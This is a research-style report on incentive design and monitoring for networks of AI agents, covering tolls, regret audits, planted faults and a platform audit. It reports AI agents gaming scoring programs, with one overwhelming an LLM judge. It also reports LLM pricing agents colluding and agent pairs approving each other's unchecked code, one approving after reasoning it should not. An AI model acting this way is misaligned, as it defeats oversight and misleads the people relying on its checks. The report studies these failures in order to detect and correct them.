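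A designer can get around the problem by assuming that agents choose somewhat randomly, picking better options more often. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024) make this assumption in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*. It gives each agent a single predictable response that changes smoothly with the incentive. How much this helps depends on the amount of randomness. In one version of Wei and colleagues' example, with a small amount of randomness, agent 1 switches 12 percent of the time at a payment of 0.9, but less than once in 20,000 tries at 0.5. With ten times as much randomness, it would switch 27 percent of the time at 0.5. The designer would then see a benefit from small payments, but might badly misjudge agents that actually choose with little or no randomness.

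Their method estimates the gradient from records of agents' actions, so the designer doesn't need to know how the agents learn. It also allows for many types of agent with different preferences. It suits a platform better than a method that requires access to parameters, provided the agents have come close to their best response before the designer measures it.

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, take a different approach. The computer chooses the incentive and the agent's behaviour together, but subtracts a penalty if the behaviour would earn the agent less than its best response. For agent 1 in the example, let p be the payment (up to 1) and y the probability of switching. An agent that switches gives up 1 − p, so the computer maximises

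5y − p − λ × y(1 − p),

where λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, the answer is y = 1 and p = 0, meaning that the agent switches for nothing, which the real agent would refuse to do. With λ = 3, a search that starts from zero first raises y and then p, and ends at the correct payment of 1. With λ = 10, the search never leaves zero, because the penalty for switching unpaid outweighs the gain of 5.

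Shen and colleagues prove that their method converges and that a solution to the penalised problem approximately solves the original one. A heavier penalty gives a closer match but requires more steps. Their proofs cover a single learning agent or two agents in direct competition.

Wei and colleagues use a similar method for several agents, with a weight that the algorithm recalculates at every step. They prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, which may be a poor one. In their main experiment, two simulated robots can earn 10 at one goal or 8 at either of two others, and the designer wants them to choose the goals worth 8. The researchers ran the calculation from three different initial guesses about the robots' behaviour, each time with starting payments of 2.

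| Initial guess | Final payment to robot 1 | Final payment to robot 2 | Designer's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots do what pays them best | 1.62 | 1.82 | 0.07 |
| Both do what the designer wants | 3.23 | 4.36 | 8.94 |
| Robot 1 probably does, robot 2 probably doesn't | 3.23 | 0.51 | 1.75 |

The most realistic starting guess led to the worst result. A designer should therefore run the calculation from many starting points and compare the results, even when the algorithm comes with a proof of convergence. The proof also assumes that the designer knows each agent's options and rewards, and that the agents' actions jointly affect the designer's result but no agent's action affects another agent. It therefore does not cover agents that trade or compete for a shared server.

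### Payments that shrink over time

When a game has both a good and a bad equilibrium, the designer may need to pay only until the agents reach the good one. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, show how to do this with payments whose average falls to zero. They assume only that each agent's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. An agent's regret is the difference between what it would have earned by using its best single strategy in every round and what it actually earned.

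Suppose two agents exchange data in either an old format, A, or a better one, B. Each earns 0.5 per round if both use A, 1 if both use B, and nothing if they differ. Both agents using A and both using B are stable equilibria, so the agents can stay with A indefinitely. The designer offers each agent a small bonus α for using B, plus another 1 if the other agent uses A.

| Other agent uses | Agent earns with A | Agent earns with B, including payments |
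|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 + α |
| B | 0 | 1 + α |

B is now better whatever the other agent does, so a no-regret learner will eventually use it almost all the time. As both agents adopt B, the designer rarely has to pay the 1, which leaves only α to pay. α can be smaller if the designer plans for more rounds, because even a tiny advantage adds up.

However, the payments fall slowly. For two agents whose total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, the theorem allows an α of 0.28 over 10,000 rounds and 0.028 over 100 million. It guarantees an average payment per agent of at most twice α, but the total can still reach millions over 100 million rounds. Zhang and colleagues did not try to tighten these limits, so actual payments might be much lower.

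They also prove that no fixed total budget can guarantee success, because some no-regret learners could wait until the money ran out and then return to A for good. Many real agents would probably stay with B once they reached it, but the designer can't count on that without knowing more about how they learn.

Steering is harder when an agent's choice comes up only in some rounds and the designer can't see what the agent would have done in the others. A bonus available in one round out of ten has to be ten times as large to have the same average effect. Zhang and colleagues show that no fixed cap on the payment per round works for all such games. If the cap can grow with the number of rounds, steering is possible, but the average payment falls even more slowly.

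The target also has to be an equilibrium already. In the earlier ten-agent example, having five agents on server B is not an equilibrium, so the designer would need a permanent toll. Some language models may also not be no-regret learners. Grok 4.20, for example, kept contributing to the shared pool even at zero risk. Those games lasted only ten rounds, too short to test the assumption properly, but a designer should check that agents respond to a bonus before relying on the theorem.

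### Language models as designers and test subjects

The methods so far adjust numbers, whereas *LLM Economist* (2025) uses language models both to design taxes and to simulate the workers who pay them. Each simulated worker has an invented biography based on US census statistics on income and demographics. The worker sees its pre-tax income and decides how much to work, weighing what it can buy against a language model's judgment of how satisfied a person with that biography would be. The process runs on text, so no one has to write a formula for each worker's preferences or differentiate through a learning update.

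This makes it easy to simulate a varied population, but census data makes only the workers' incomes and backgrounds realistic, not necessarily their responses to a tax. Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change those responses, as one added sentence changed Claude's behavior in the collective-risk game, so a designer could get very different tax schedules from two reasonable versions of the same prompt.

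The approach is more convincing when the agents on the platform are themselves language models, because the designer can test an incentive on the same models, with the same prompts and tools, instead of using language models to stand in for people. The results hold only until an owner changes the model or the prompt.

### When an incentive fits only the simulator

The main objection to all of these methods is that an incentive tuned on simulated agents may work only because of a feature of the simulator. In the toll example, the search found a toll of 0.5 for users who respond as x = 1 − t. If real users respond twice as strongly, so that x = 1 − 2t, a toll of 0.5 empties route 1. The social cost is then 1, the same as without a toll, while the simulation still predicts 0.75.

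Yang and colleagues saw something similar happen during training. In one run, MetaGrad raised its welfare score early on by taxing skilled agents heavily, which made incomes almost equal before the agents had adapted. The agents then worked less, and by about 8,900 episodes productivity had fallen to its lowest level. MetaGrad later changed the taxes and productivity recovered, but a designer who had stopped training at the early peak in welfare would have chosen a policy that was about to fail.

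Reading the finished policy may not reveal such a problem. The AI Economist's tax rates rose and fell from bracket to bracket, and changed with the number of agents and with who lived near the resources. Zheng and colleagues say that the worlds are too complex for an intuitive explanation of these rates, and that the results are not ready for use as real policy. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up, describes its work as a proof of concept and does not endorse the learned policies for policymaking.

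An incentive formula derived by hand is open to the same objection, because it also rests on assumptions about how agents behave. Saez's formula did worse than the learned taxes once agents could trade. The designer's best protection is to test the incentive on agents that weren't used to tune it.

This means the designer sets some agents aside for testing before the search begins. These should differ from the tuning agents in ways that real agents might, such as their developer, prompt or how they learn. Some test groups should mix models, since one Qwen agent was enough to make most groups of Gemini agents fail. After the search, the designer holds the incentive constant and lets the test agents adapt until their behaviour stops changing, which would show whether a gain is temporary, like MetaGrad's. It is also worth training at least one agent to profit from the incentive at the group's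 expense. If the designer then adjusts the incentive to suit the test agents, the next test needs new agents.

When test groups respond differently, the designer can choose an incentive that works tolerably for all of them. If users might respond to a toll t as either x = 1 − t or x = 1 − 2t, a toll of one third gives a social cost of 0.78 in both cases, slightly worse than the 0.75 the designer could achieve by knowing which response was right.

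A small live trial can then narrow the range. A toll of 0.1 should reduce the share of users on route 1 to 90 percent if the simulation is right, but to 80 percent if real users respond twice as strongly. The designer would discover the error before the toll reached 0.5. The trial can still miss a threshold at a higher toll, where many agents switch at once.

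## Monitoring a running network for signs of bad incentives

An incentive that passed every test before launch can still fail later, because owners switch models, agents learn from what they earn, and new agents arrive. An operator therefore has to keep measuring, and it makes sense to check four things in this order: whether the platform pays what it announced, whether the proxy still tracks the goal, how concentrated the rewards are, and whether agents behave as competitors would. The later measurements are easy to misread without the earlier ones. For example, rewards might be concentrated among a few agents because of a bug in the payment code.

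### Comparing payments with the announced rule

For this check, the operator takes the log of rewarded actions, calculates what each should have earned under the published rule, and compares the result with what the agent's account received. Differences that cluster in one type of action often point to a condition in the code that the published rule omits. Running a few test actions from a separate account also helps, since the log contains only cases that some agent has already tried.

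If the announced reward differs from what the platform pays, agents that read the announcement in their context may act on the promised reward, while operators who copy the highest earners select for the behavior the platform actually pays for.

### Checking the proxy against the goal

The operator draws a random sample of rewarded work, has someone examine it thoroughly, and records how much of it deserved the reward. If the proxy keeps rising while the audited quality stays flat, the agents are probably learning to satisfy the proxy. A few hundred items are too few to reveal a small change. It also helps to sample the most highly rewarded work separately, because gaming should be most common there.

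Sometimes the scoring program is at fault. *Veritas* (2026) audits the official scoring programs of several benchmarks for AI agents. In Agents' Last Exam, the programs for 27 of the 82 audited tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In DeepSWE, the programs for 36 of 106 audited tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece missing. For part of the audit, a language-model agent read each program and wrote answers that it might score incorrectly, and a second agent tried to refute each finding. The researchers confirmed a defect only after running an answer through the real program. They also tested the auditing agent on one correct program and one with a planted defect.

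Agents can find such holes without help. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent trained with a scoring program as its reward, which included a language model as judge. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and won approval for bad work. Adding a check on style stopped this. The paper also tests the scoring program by altering correct answers, in ways known to either keep them correct or make them wrong, and checking whether the verdicts change accordingly. An operator could repeat that test whenever it updates the judge.

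### Measuring concentration

The top-k share is the total reward of the k highest-earning agents divided by the total reward of all agents. The Gini coefficient uses the whole distribution:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n²m),

where x_i is agent i's reward, n is the number of agents and m is the average reward. It is 0 if all agents earn the same and (n − 1)/n if one agent earns everything.

Both measures depend on who counts as one agent. Suppose five agents earn 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10.

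| Case | Gini | Top-2 share |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate agents | 0.36 | 70% |
| The largest divides its earnings among five accounts | 0.09 | 30% |
| The two largest turn out to have one owner | 0.45 | 80% |

The owners earn the same amounts in every row. The effect can be just as large in practice. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured concentration in one day of an auction on the Ethereum blockchain using the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. The index was 0.066 across 40 bidding identities, but 0.228 once they grouped those identities into 23 operators. A network operator should therefore report concentration both by account and by owner.

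High concentration may mean only that one agent is better than the rest. A sudden change in concentration is stronger evidence of a bad incentive, particularly if audited quality has not changed with it.

### Regret audits of pricing agents

Operators often can't calculate the profit index for collusion. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs only one seller's data. It asks how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others, given what its rivals did. They call this calibrated regret:

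R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ_t [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)].

Here p_t is the price in round t, u_t(p) is the profit that a price of p would have earned in that round, T is the number of rounds, and σ is a replacement rule such as "whenever the price was 0.66, charge 0.60". A competitive seller charges roughly the most profitable price, so its regret shrinks towards zero as it learns. A colluding seller keeps passing up a profitable price cut, so its regret stays positive.

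In the paper's example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55, but seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and matches seller 2's price for everyone else. Working through the example gives seller 1 these average profits per buyer:

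| Price for low-value buyers / others | From low-value buyers | From others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 / 0.66 (actual) | 0.020 | 0.158 | 0.178 |
| 0.52 / 0.52 (best single price) | 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.171 | 0.191 |
| 0.30 / 0.52 (best replacement) | 0.020 | 0.177 | 0.197 |

The simpler kind of regret used for steering agents compares the seller's earnings with what its best single price would have earned. Seller 1 looks competitive on that test because a single price would have earned it slightly less. It does not look competitive under calibrated regret, because replacing 0.66 with 0.52 and leaving 0.30 alone would have added 0.019 per buyer, or 11 percent. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the simpler test can fail even when neither seller has private information. One seller can lead another that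 uses a common type of learning program into high prices that benefit both, and both still pass the test.

The auditor doesn't see what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge. In the original version, the seller must choose prices at random with known probabilities, giving every price some chance of appearing. The auditor can then give more weight to the rarer prices. If 0.60 had a 10 percent chance, a sale at 0.60 counts ten times. In the 2025 version, some prices can have no chance of appearing, and the auditor assumes the worst that the data allow about prices the seller never tried. If the seller states no probabilities, as when a language model just names a price, the auditor can instead use the frequency of each price over a period in which the seller's behaviour changes little.

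A more serious weakness is that the auditor may not know the seller's cost. The audit passes a seller if its prices would be competitive for even one cost in the range the auditor considers plausible. In the example, a seller that charged everyone 0.66 would pass if the auditor considered a cost of 0.38 plausible, although the true cost is 0.10. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning sellers, whose high prices failed the audit when the cost range was narrow and passed when it was wide.

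A seller can also fail the test without colluding, because it prices badly. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the test catches both programs that make statistical mistakes and programs that learn collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat. An operator who wants to stop high prices may not mind which kind it catches, but should investigate before accusing anyone of collusion. An operator who knows the competitive price can watch prices directly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* simulates a regulator whose penalties fall mainly in periods when prices stay above that level and shrink as prices return to it.

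### High prices without threats

If every seller has low calibrated regret, prices end up competitive. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can fail to become competitive if only one of two sellers has low calibrated regret, even though neither threatens the other.

Suppose two sellers have zero costs, and each round one buyer, willing to pay up to 1, buys from the cheaper seller. Seller A sets its price with a no-regret learning program. Seller B draws its price from a fixed distribution and never reacts to A. The chance that B charges at least p is 0.37/p for any p between 0.37 and 1, so B charges exactly 1 in 37 percent of rounds. Any price from 0.37 to just under 1 therefore earns A about 0.37 per round on average, and B can adjust its distribution slightly so that a price just under 1 earns A the most. Once A has learned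 to charge that price, A makes the sale when B charges 1, and B makes it in the other 63 percent of rounds, also earning about 0.37 per round on average. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, although competition should have driven the price close to zero.

B could earn more for a while by always charging just less than A, so it would fail the calibrated test. It doesn't do so because A would soon learn to undercut it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay within a constant factor of the monopoly price whichever no-regret program A uses, provided B earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The proven factor is small, but their numerical evidence suggests the true factor is at least 0.74.

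The result is compatible with regret audits, but it means that an operator has to audit every seller. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) likewise describes a competitive outcome when all sellers meet the stricter standard and equilibria with high prices when one seller merely has no regret. Xu and colleagues show that even auditing every agent separately can miss coordination that is visible only when the auditor compares agents with one another.

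### Paying checkers to check

Most of these measurements depend on somebody examining work, and a checker can save effort by approving everything. Suppose the operator plants faults in some items, inserting errors on purpose so that it knows the right verdict. A checker earns 1 for each correct verdict and loses 5 for approving a planted fault, and inspecting an item costs it 0.3. Let q be the share of items with planted faults.

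| Checker's choice | Sound item | Planted fault | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Approve without looking | 1 | −5 | 1 − 6q |

The checker gains by inspecting when q(1 + 5) is more than 0.3, which means more than 5 percent of the items must be planted faults. If an inspection finds only 80 percent of faults, the share must exceed 6.25 percent. Raising the penalty to 11 would lower the 5 percent threshold to 2.5 percent, but the operator would have to collect a larger deposit from the checker.

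If all work is honest and no faults are planted, checkers spend money and find nothing, so they stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable again. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that if checkers report only "success" or "fail" and checking costs anything, no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which the worker and the checkers are always honest. *opML* (2024) finds that workers instead cheat at random and checkers check at random, at rates that depend on the payoffs.

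Harsher penalties for workers do not solve this. Suppose there are no planted faults, but every missed fault is eventually discovered and the checker loses 5 for it. The checker is then indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when exactly 5 percent of the work is faulty. A worker gains 1 by cheating unnoticed and loses 4 if caught, so it is indifferent between cheating and working honestly when the checker inspects 20 percent of items. If the operator raises the worker's loss to 9, inspections fall to 10 percent, and faulty work stays at 5 percent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports this "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI that solves problems and one that audits it, where the solver's good behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs. The paper adds that later research has debated whether the paradox holds in repeated games and games with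 more players.

An operator who can commit to an inspection rate avoids the paradox and doesn't need to check everything. With a penalty of 4 for the worker, inspecting slightly more than a fifth of items at random makes cheating unprofitable, if workers can't predict which ones. The operator then needs to plant faults in just over 5 percent of the items it sends to the checker, or about 1 percent of all the work. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes random checks of work in a training run spread over computers that the organisers did not trust.

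Paying for planted errors has precedents. *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (2019) describes how Truebit, a service for outsourced computation, occasionally rewards workers for giving wrong answers and uses a jackpot funded by fees to pay whoever finds the errors. In economics, Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) works out when a contract can make a monitor do its job even though its observations are private and costly.

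A planted fault can cause harm if it reaches a customer, so the operator has to remove it after the check or choose one that does no damage. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* uses harmless faults in AI training, where a checker repeats a stage of training and compares the results. In some stages, the worker uses a different random seed, which gives a different result but an equally valid model. These "flags" come in two kinds, and a checker that finds a mismatch has to do further work to identify which kind it is. A guess would be wrong half the time, and the checker loses more for a wrong answer than it earns for a right one. In the experiments, the worker flagged 20 percent of stages. In theory, the reward for finding a flag must be more than 1.75 times the cost of checking a stage.

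When nobody knows the right answer, the operator can compare the checkers' reports with one another. *It Takes Two* (2024) proposes peer prediction, a family of methods that base each checker's reward on how its report relates to other checkers' reports. A simple bonus for agreement would fail because checkers that approved each other's work without looking would always agree.

The 5 percent threshold also assumes that the checker responds to payoffs, but the agents in the collective-risk game mostly did not. An operator can test this assumption by planting faults in 2 percent of items for one group of checkers and 10 percent for another, then comparing how often each group opens the evidence. The planted faults must look like real ones, or the checkers will learn to spot only the planted ones.

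### The AITRAP audit

AITRAP is a public platform, launched in October 2026, where 22 agents running different language models earn credits for adding steps of reasoning to shared problems. Lei and Lei (2026) audited it from 16 to 25 October in *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*. By the end of the audit, it held about 96,000 steps, or nodes. The platform changed its rules twice during the audit. On 19 October it replaced a steep tax on daily earnings with a milder one. On 21 October it raised the rewards for branching, merging and reworking lines of reasoning. At the same time, it changed the software that chose some agents' actions, removing a hard-coded preference for extending existing lines.

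The rewards were smaller than announced. The platform promised a tenfold reward for extending a line of reasoning at a depth of four or more. In the typical case, the code credited a basic reward of 100, a bonus of 180 and a deferred reward of 5, which is 2.85 times the basic reward. The code apparently applied the multiplier to a base of 20, since 20 × (10 − 1) = 180. The total includes the deferred 5, which the platform had recorded but not yet paid.

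The code also contained a rule to stop agents from farming the bonus by extending their own nodes. It paid the bonus only if the first extension of a node came from another agent. If a node's creator extended it first, an honest agent that extended it later could not earn the bonus either. Lei and Lei suggest paying for the first extension by another agent instead, which would keep the protection and remove the side effect. Their description of the bonus rule went through five versions in three days as participants found counterexamples in the public data, and some nodes still met every known condition without earning a bonus.

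To measure concentration, they used each agent's activity score, its credits after taxes, refunds and bonuses.

| Measure | 19 October, before the changes | 25 October, after both |
|---|---|---|
| Top-4 share | 97.2% | 49.4% |
| Top-4 share, counting linked agents as one | Not reported | 56.7% |
| Top-10 share | Not recorded | 92–93% |
| Gini coefficient | Not reported | 0.577 |

The top four agents lost about half of the total, but most of it went to the next six, and the remaining 12 held only 7 to 8 percent. The top-10 share, which includes the top four, must have been at least 97.2 percent earlier, so it also fell, but much less. An operator who tracked only the top-4 share would have thought the network far more equal than the top-10 share suggests. The Gini coefficient's 95 percent interval, 0.41 to 0.72, is too wide to show whether the coefficient exceeded the 0.7 that Lei and Lei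 had predicted.

The audit can't show what caused the change. The two rule changes came two days apart, and the second combined new rewards with new software for choosing actions, so the software alone may have changed how some agents behaved. To separate these effects, the researchers would have had to introduce the changes one at a time or to only some of the agents. They also didn't register their predictions in advance, and they revised the thresholds several times during the discussion.

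The first author, Lei Zhenbing, also has a conflict of interest because he created the platform and introduced both changes. The paper states that he operates none of the 22 agents, but also that he used one agent's account to create three test nodes and all four nodes that illustrate the bonus rule. The public data make the payment findings easier to check than the rest, though outsiders would still have to rely on whatever data the platform exposes.

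The paper's strongest statistical claim is that the number of events per node fell from 7.36 to 7.07 over ten readings, with a p-value below 0.0001 in a trend test. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test assumes independent readings. Each reading divides all events so far by all nodes so far, so it repeats nearly all the data in the one before. Six of the ten readings also come from a single day, and the decline began before either rule change. The ratio could have fallen just because many nodes were new and had little time to attract events. A fairer comparison would count the events in each node's first 24 hours and group nodes by the day they were created.

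Lei and Lei did not check a sample of nodes for whether the reasoning was good. One agent had a score of 7,782 from 8 nodes, while another had 178 from 3,533 nodes. The first may have written unusually useful steps, or it may have placed them early, where many others had to build on them. The reward data alone are not enough to tell which.

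## Changing incentives in a running network

When monitoring reveals a bad incentive, the operator has to change it while the agents are still working. By then the agents have adapted to one another, may remember the old incentive, and may hold contracts they signed under it. A change that would have prevented the problem at launch may therefore fail to fix it later.

A careful operator can work through seven steps:

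1. Find out what sustains the behaviour now, which may differ from what started it.
2. Choose a lever that acts on this cause.
3. Test it on copies of the agents or on part of the network.
4. Decide what result would justify reversing the change, and prepare the reversal.
5. Change one thing.
6. Hold everything else constant until behaviour settles.
7. Compare the outcome with a prediction made before the change.

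AITRAP skipped the fifth step by introducing new rewards and new software for choosing actions at the same time, so nobody could tell which change had spread out the earnings.

### Why a behaviour can outlast its incentive

Hysteresis means that a behaviour persists after the incentive that produced it has gone. Sometimes the payoffs cause it. In the earlier example of two data formats, a bonus of 0.6 for the new format makes both agents switch, because it exceeds the 0.5 they earn with the old one. If the operator then withdraws the bonus, they stay with the new format, because an agent that went back alone would earn nothing. To bring them back, the operator would have to pay each agent more than the 1 per round it now earns.

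Memory can have the same effect. In an October 2026 preprint, Cahyono studied the game in which two agents approve each other's code without the evidence the rules require. Each pair played with the reward until both agents had approved in two episodes. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and resumed play from it several times, changing one factor each time, so every comparison started from the same memories. The study used 45 histories from three models and 1,325 runs. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents approved.

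| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and a fresh agent replaces one of the pair | 0% | 0% | 0% |
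| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never had a reward never colluded, so the reward started the behaviour. Once a pair was colluding, ending the reward made little difference. Telling the agents that the reward had ended lowered GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate, but not consistently from one history to the next. One DeepSeek agent wrote in its private reasoning that the reward had stopped and that it should follow the protocol, then approved anyway.

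The 10-point penalty for each approval without the evidence only cancelled the 10 points an agent earned for approving sound work, and rejecting sound work also earned nothing. Rejecting work could therefore benefit an agent only when the work was faulty, which was uncommon. The test also lasted just four episodes. A larger penalty might have had more effect. Adding an audit message that named the violation lowered GPT-6-Luna's rate of approving without the evidence in all 15 histories, but the other two models mostly continued to do so.

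After the reward stopped, replacing one agent ended joint approval because the newcomer always rejected. The agent that stayed still approved unchecked work in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its verdicts (in the order of the table). If the reward continued, newcomers learned to approve as well. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, all 15 with DeepSeek and 13 of 15 with Gemini. Choosing a newcomer from a different developer did not prevent this, since collusion returned in 69 of 90 such runs.

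Deleting only part of the agents' memory had unpredictable results. Without their past chat, GPT-6-Luna agents stopped colluding, but Gemini agents still colluded in 45 percent of episodes and DeepSeek agents in all of them.

The most reliable remedy was to repair the channel, because the old rule had been impossible to follow. Cahyono told colluding agents that complete logs could now get through, without imposing a penalty or a reset, and planted faults in one agent's work. The other agent accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with no memory of colluding accepted none.

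These results come from one game and only from pairs that began colluding within ten episodes, which may be the pairs least likely to stop. The task also matters. In a small trial with database searches that used five GPT-6-Luna histories, telling the agents that the reward had ended cut joint approval to 1 episode in 25.

### Matching the lever to the cause

An operator can diagnose a problem in much the same way, because software agents are easy to copy. The operator saves the agents' state, runs copies in a sandbox, and removes one possible cause at a time.

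| What sustains the behaviour | What the copies would show | Suitable lever |
|---|---|---|
| The current reward | The behaviour fades soon after the reward stops | Change the reward |
| A rule that agents cannot follow while doing their job | It stops once they are able to comply | Repair the rule or the tools |
| What the agents remember | Experienced agents continue without the reward, but fresh ones do not start | Explain the violation, or trim or reset memory |
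| The benefit of doing what others do | Fresh agents join in when the others already do it | Pay enough agents to switch together |
| The model's training | Fresh agents do it even on their own | Return to an earlier version or change models |

Adding a fresh agent helps distinguish the two kinds of hysteresis. A newcomer whose partner used the new data format would use it too, because no other format would earn a reward. Cahyono's newcomers rejected unchecked work when there was no reward, even though their partners approved it, so the experienced agents' memories, rather than the payoffs, were sustaining the habit.

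Several causes can also act together. Cahyono's agents had a reward for approving, a memory of earning it, and a rule they could not obey. Fixing the rule was enough to solve the problem, so an operator should check whether agents can comply before considering how to punish them.

Resetting an agent's memory erases useful information that a repair would keep. The agent may lose track of where it is in a long project, what a customer needs and what it has promised. It also forgets which partners treated it well. Cooperation through repeated dealings depends on that knowledge, so a reset meant to end collusion can also end honest cooperation.

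The effect may not last either. When Cahyono wiped both agents' memories but kept the reward, collusion returned within five episodes in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs, 4 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs. The environment can also preserve what the agents have forgotten. In a pilot with a simulated auction, sellers with wiped memories read the public record of trades and went back to the old price. (Nobody in that auction could gain by undercutting, so there was little to pull the price away.)

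A milder option is to limit how far back agents can remember. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono let the agents keep only their last five episodes after the reward stopped. Joint approval fell to 24 percent over the next five episodes and then to zero, whereas pairs with a full memory stayed at 72 percent. A memory limit would suit short, separate jobs better than long projects. Whichever method they choose, operators should archive the memories first, as evidence and in case the reset does more harm than good.

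### When a small change does nothing

A change in incentives can address the right cause and still fail because it is too small. Some populations settle into an attractor, a pattern of collective behaviour that small changes do not shift. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, looked for a gradual response to incentives and found sudden jumps. Qian pre-registered the test, publishing the predictions and the rules of analysis before running it.

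In the July 2026 study, 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8 chose among 16 positions on a line, numbered 0 to 15, for 18 rounds. One reward peaked at position 12 and fell steadily on either side, reaching zero at position 0. Agents at position 0, the target, received a control bonus instead. Agents also earned a dividend for sharing a position with their neighbours. Qian ran nine combinations of rewards, each with the same eight random seeds (numbers that fix a simulation's random choices), for a total of 72 runs. The table gives the agents' average position.

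| Control bonus | Competing reward peaks at 3 | Peaks at 8.4 | Peaks at 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

When the bonus exceeded the peak of the competing reward, all 20 agents went to the target in every run. When it was far below the peak, they gathered at or near position 12. In the three combinations where the bonus was between two thirds and three quarters of the peak, one run in eight ended with almost all agents at the target, and most of the other runs ended with them near position 12. The run that ended at the target used the same seed in all three combinations, which suggests that early events in a run can determine where the agents settle.

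These jumps were observed, but they do not confirm a prediction. The formula Qian set out to test applies only to populations that stay spread out, and none did, so the formal result was inconclusive.

In an exploratory arm, Qian also compared two adjustments to a starting bonus of 6 and peak of 8.4. Raising the bonus to 6.5 left all eight runs near the peak, while cutting the peak to 2.4 moved all eight to the target. The peak fell by 6 but the bonus rose by only 0.5, so this doesn't show that cutting a competing reward works better than raising a bonus. A bonus of 12 would also have exceeded the peak and might have worked as well. The exact threshold is also uncertain, because no run had a bonus between 0.77 and 2 times the peak.

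Much of the jump follows from the design of the game. The agents were identical and faced the same payoffs. Every position between 0 and 12 had a lower payoff than position 12, so agents had no reason to stop halfway. If each agent went where it earned the most, the whole population would move at once when the bonus passed the peak. The clustering dividend then helped to hold groups together, though some runs settled in the wrong place, around position 10 or 13.

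A mixed population could respond much more smoothly. Suppose the best competing offer varies evenly from 4 to 12 across 20 agents. A bonus of 6 would attract five of them, and a bonus of 6.5 would attract about one more. A platform with agents from many developers may well respond this gradually, while a fleet of copies with similar instructions is more likely to switch all at once. Some models may not respond at all. In an earlier test by Qian, a model with 1.5 billion parameters spread evenly over the positions regardless of what they paid.

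Each combination in Qian's study was also a separate run, so the results don't show whether a population that had already settled at position 12 would leave when the rewards changed. Moving it might take a stronger incentive. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) simulated groups of 30 agents, running small models, that decided whether to believe a weather forecast. The researchers gradually raised the share of agents that always believed it until the others did too. When they then lowered that share to zero, the others kept believing the forecast. The experiment involved no money, but it shows that a population's history can matter as much as its current conditions.

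If a small trial has no effect, the operator shouldn't conclude that the incentive doesn't work. A search that follows the gradient could stop at a bonus of 6.5 because nothing had improved. It is safer to try a few widely spaced bonus sizes on copies of the agents, from several starting points. If one starting point in eight leads to a different outcome, trials from three starting points would miss it about two times in three.

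### Testing when agents affect one another

The usual online test, which gives a change to a random half of the users and compares the halves, can fail badly in a network. Suppose 100 tasks arrive each day and two equal groups of agents complete 50 each. The operator pays one group a bonus, and that group now completes 60, which leaves 40 for the other. The operator would conclude from the comparison that the bonus raises output by 50 percent, but the total is still 100. If the operator paid everyone the bonus, it would spend more and get the same 100 tasks.

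The operator needs to know the difference between how the whole network would perform with the bonus and without it. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) calls this difference the global treatment effect. The error in the simple comparison comes from interference, which occurs when one agent's treatment affects another's result.

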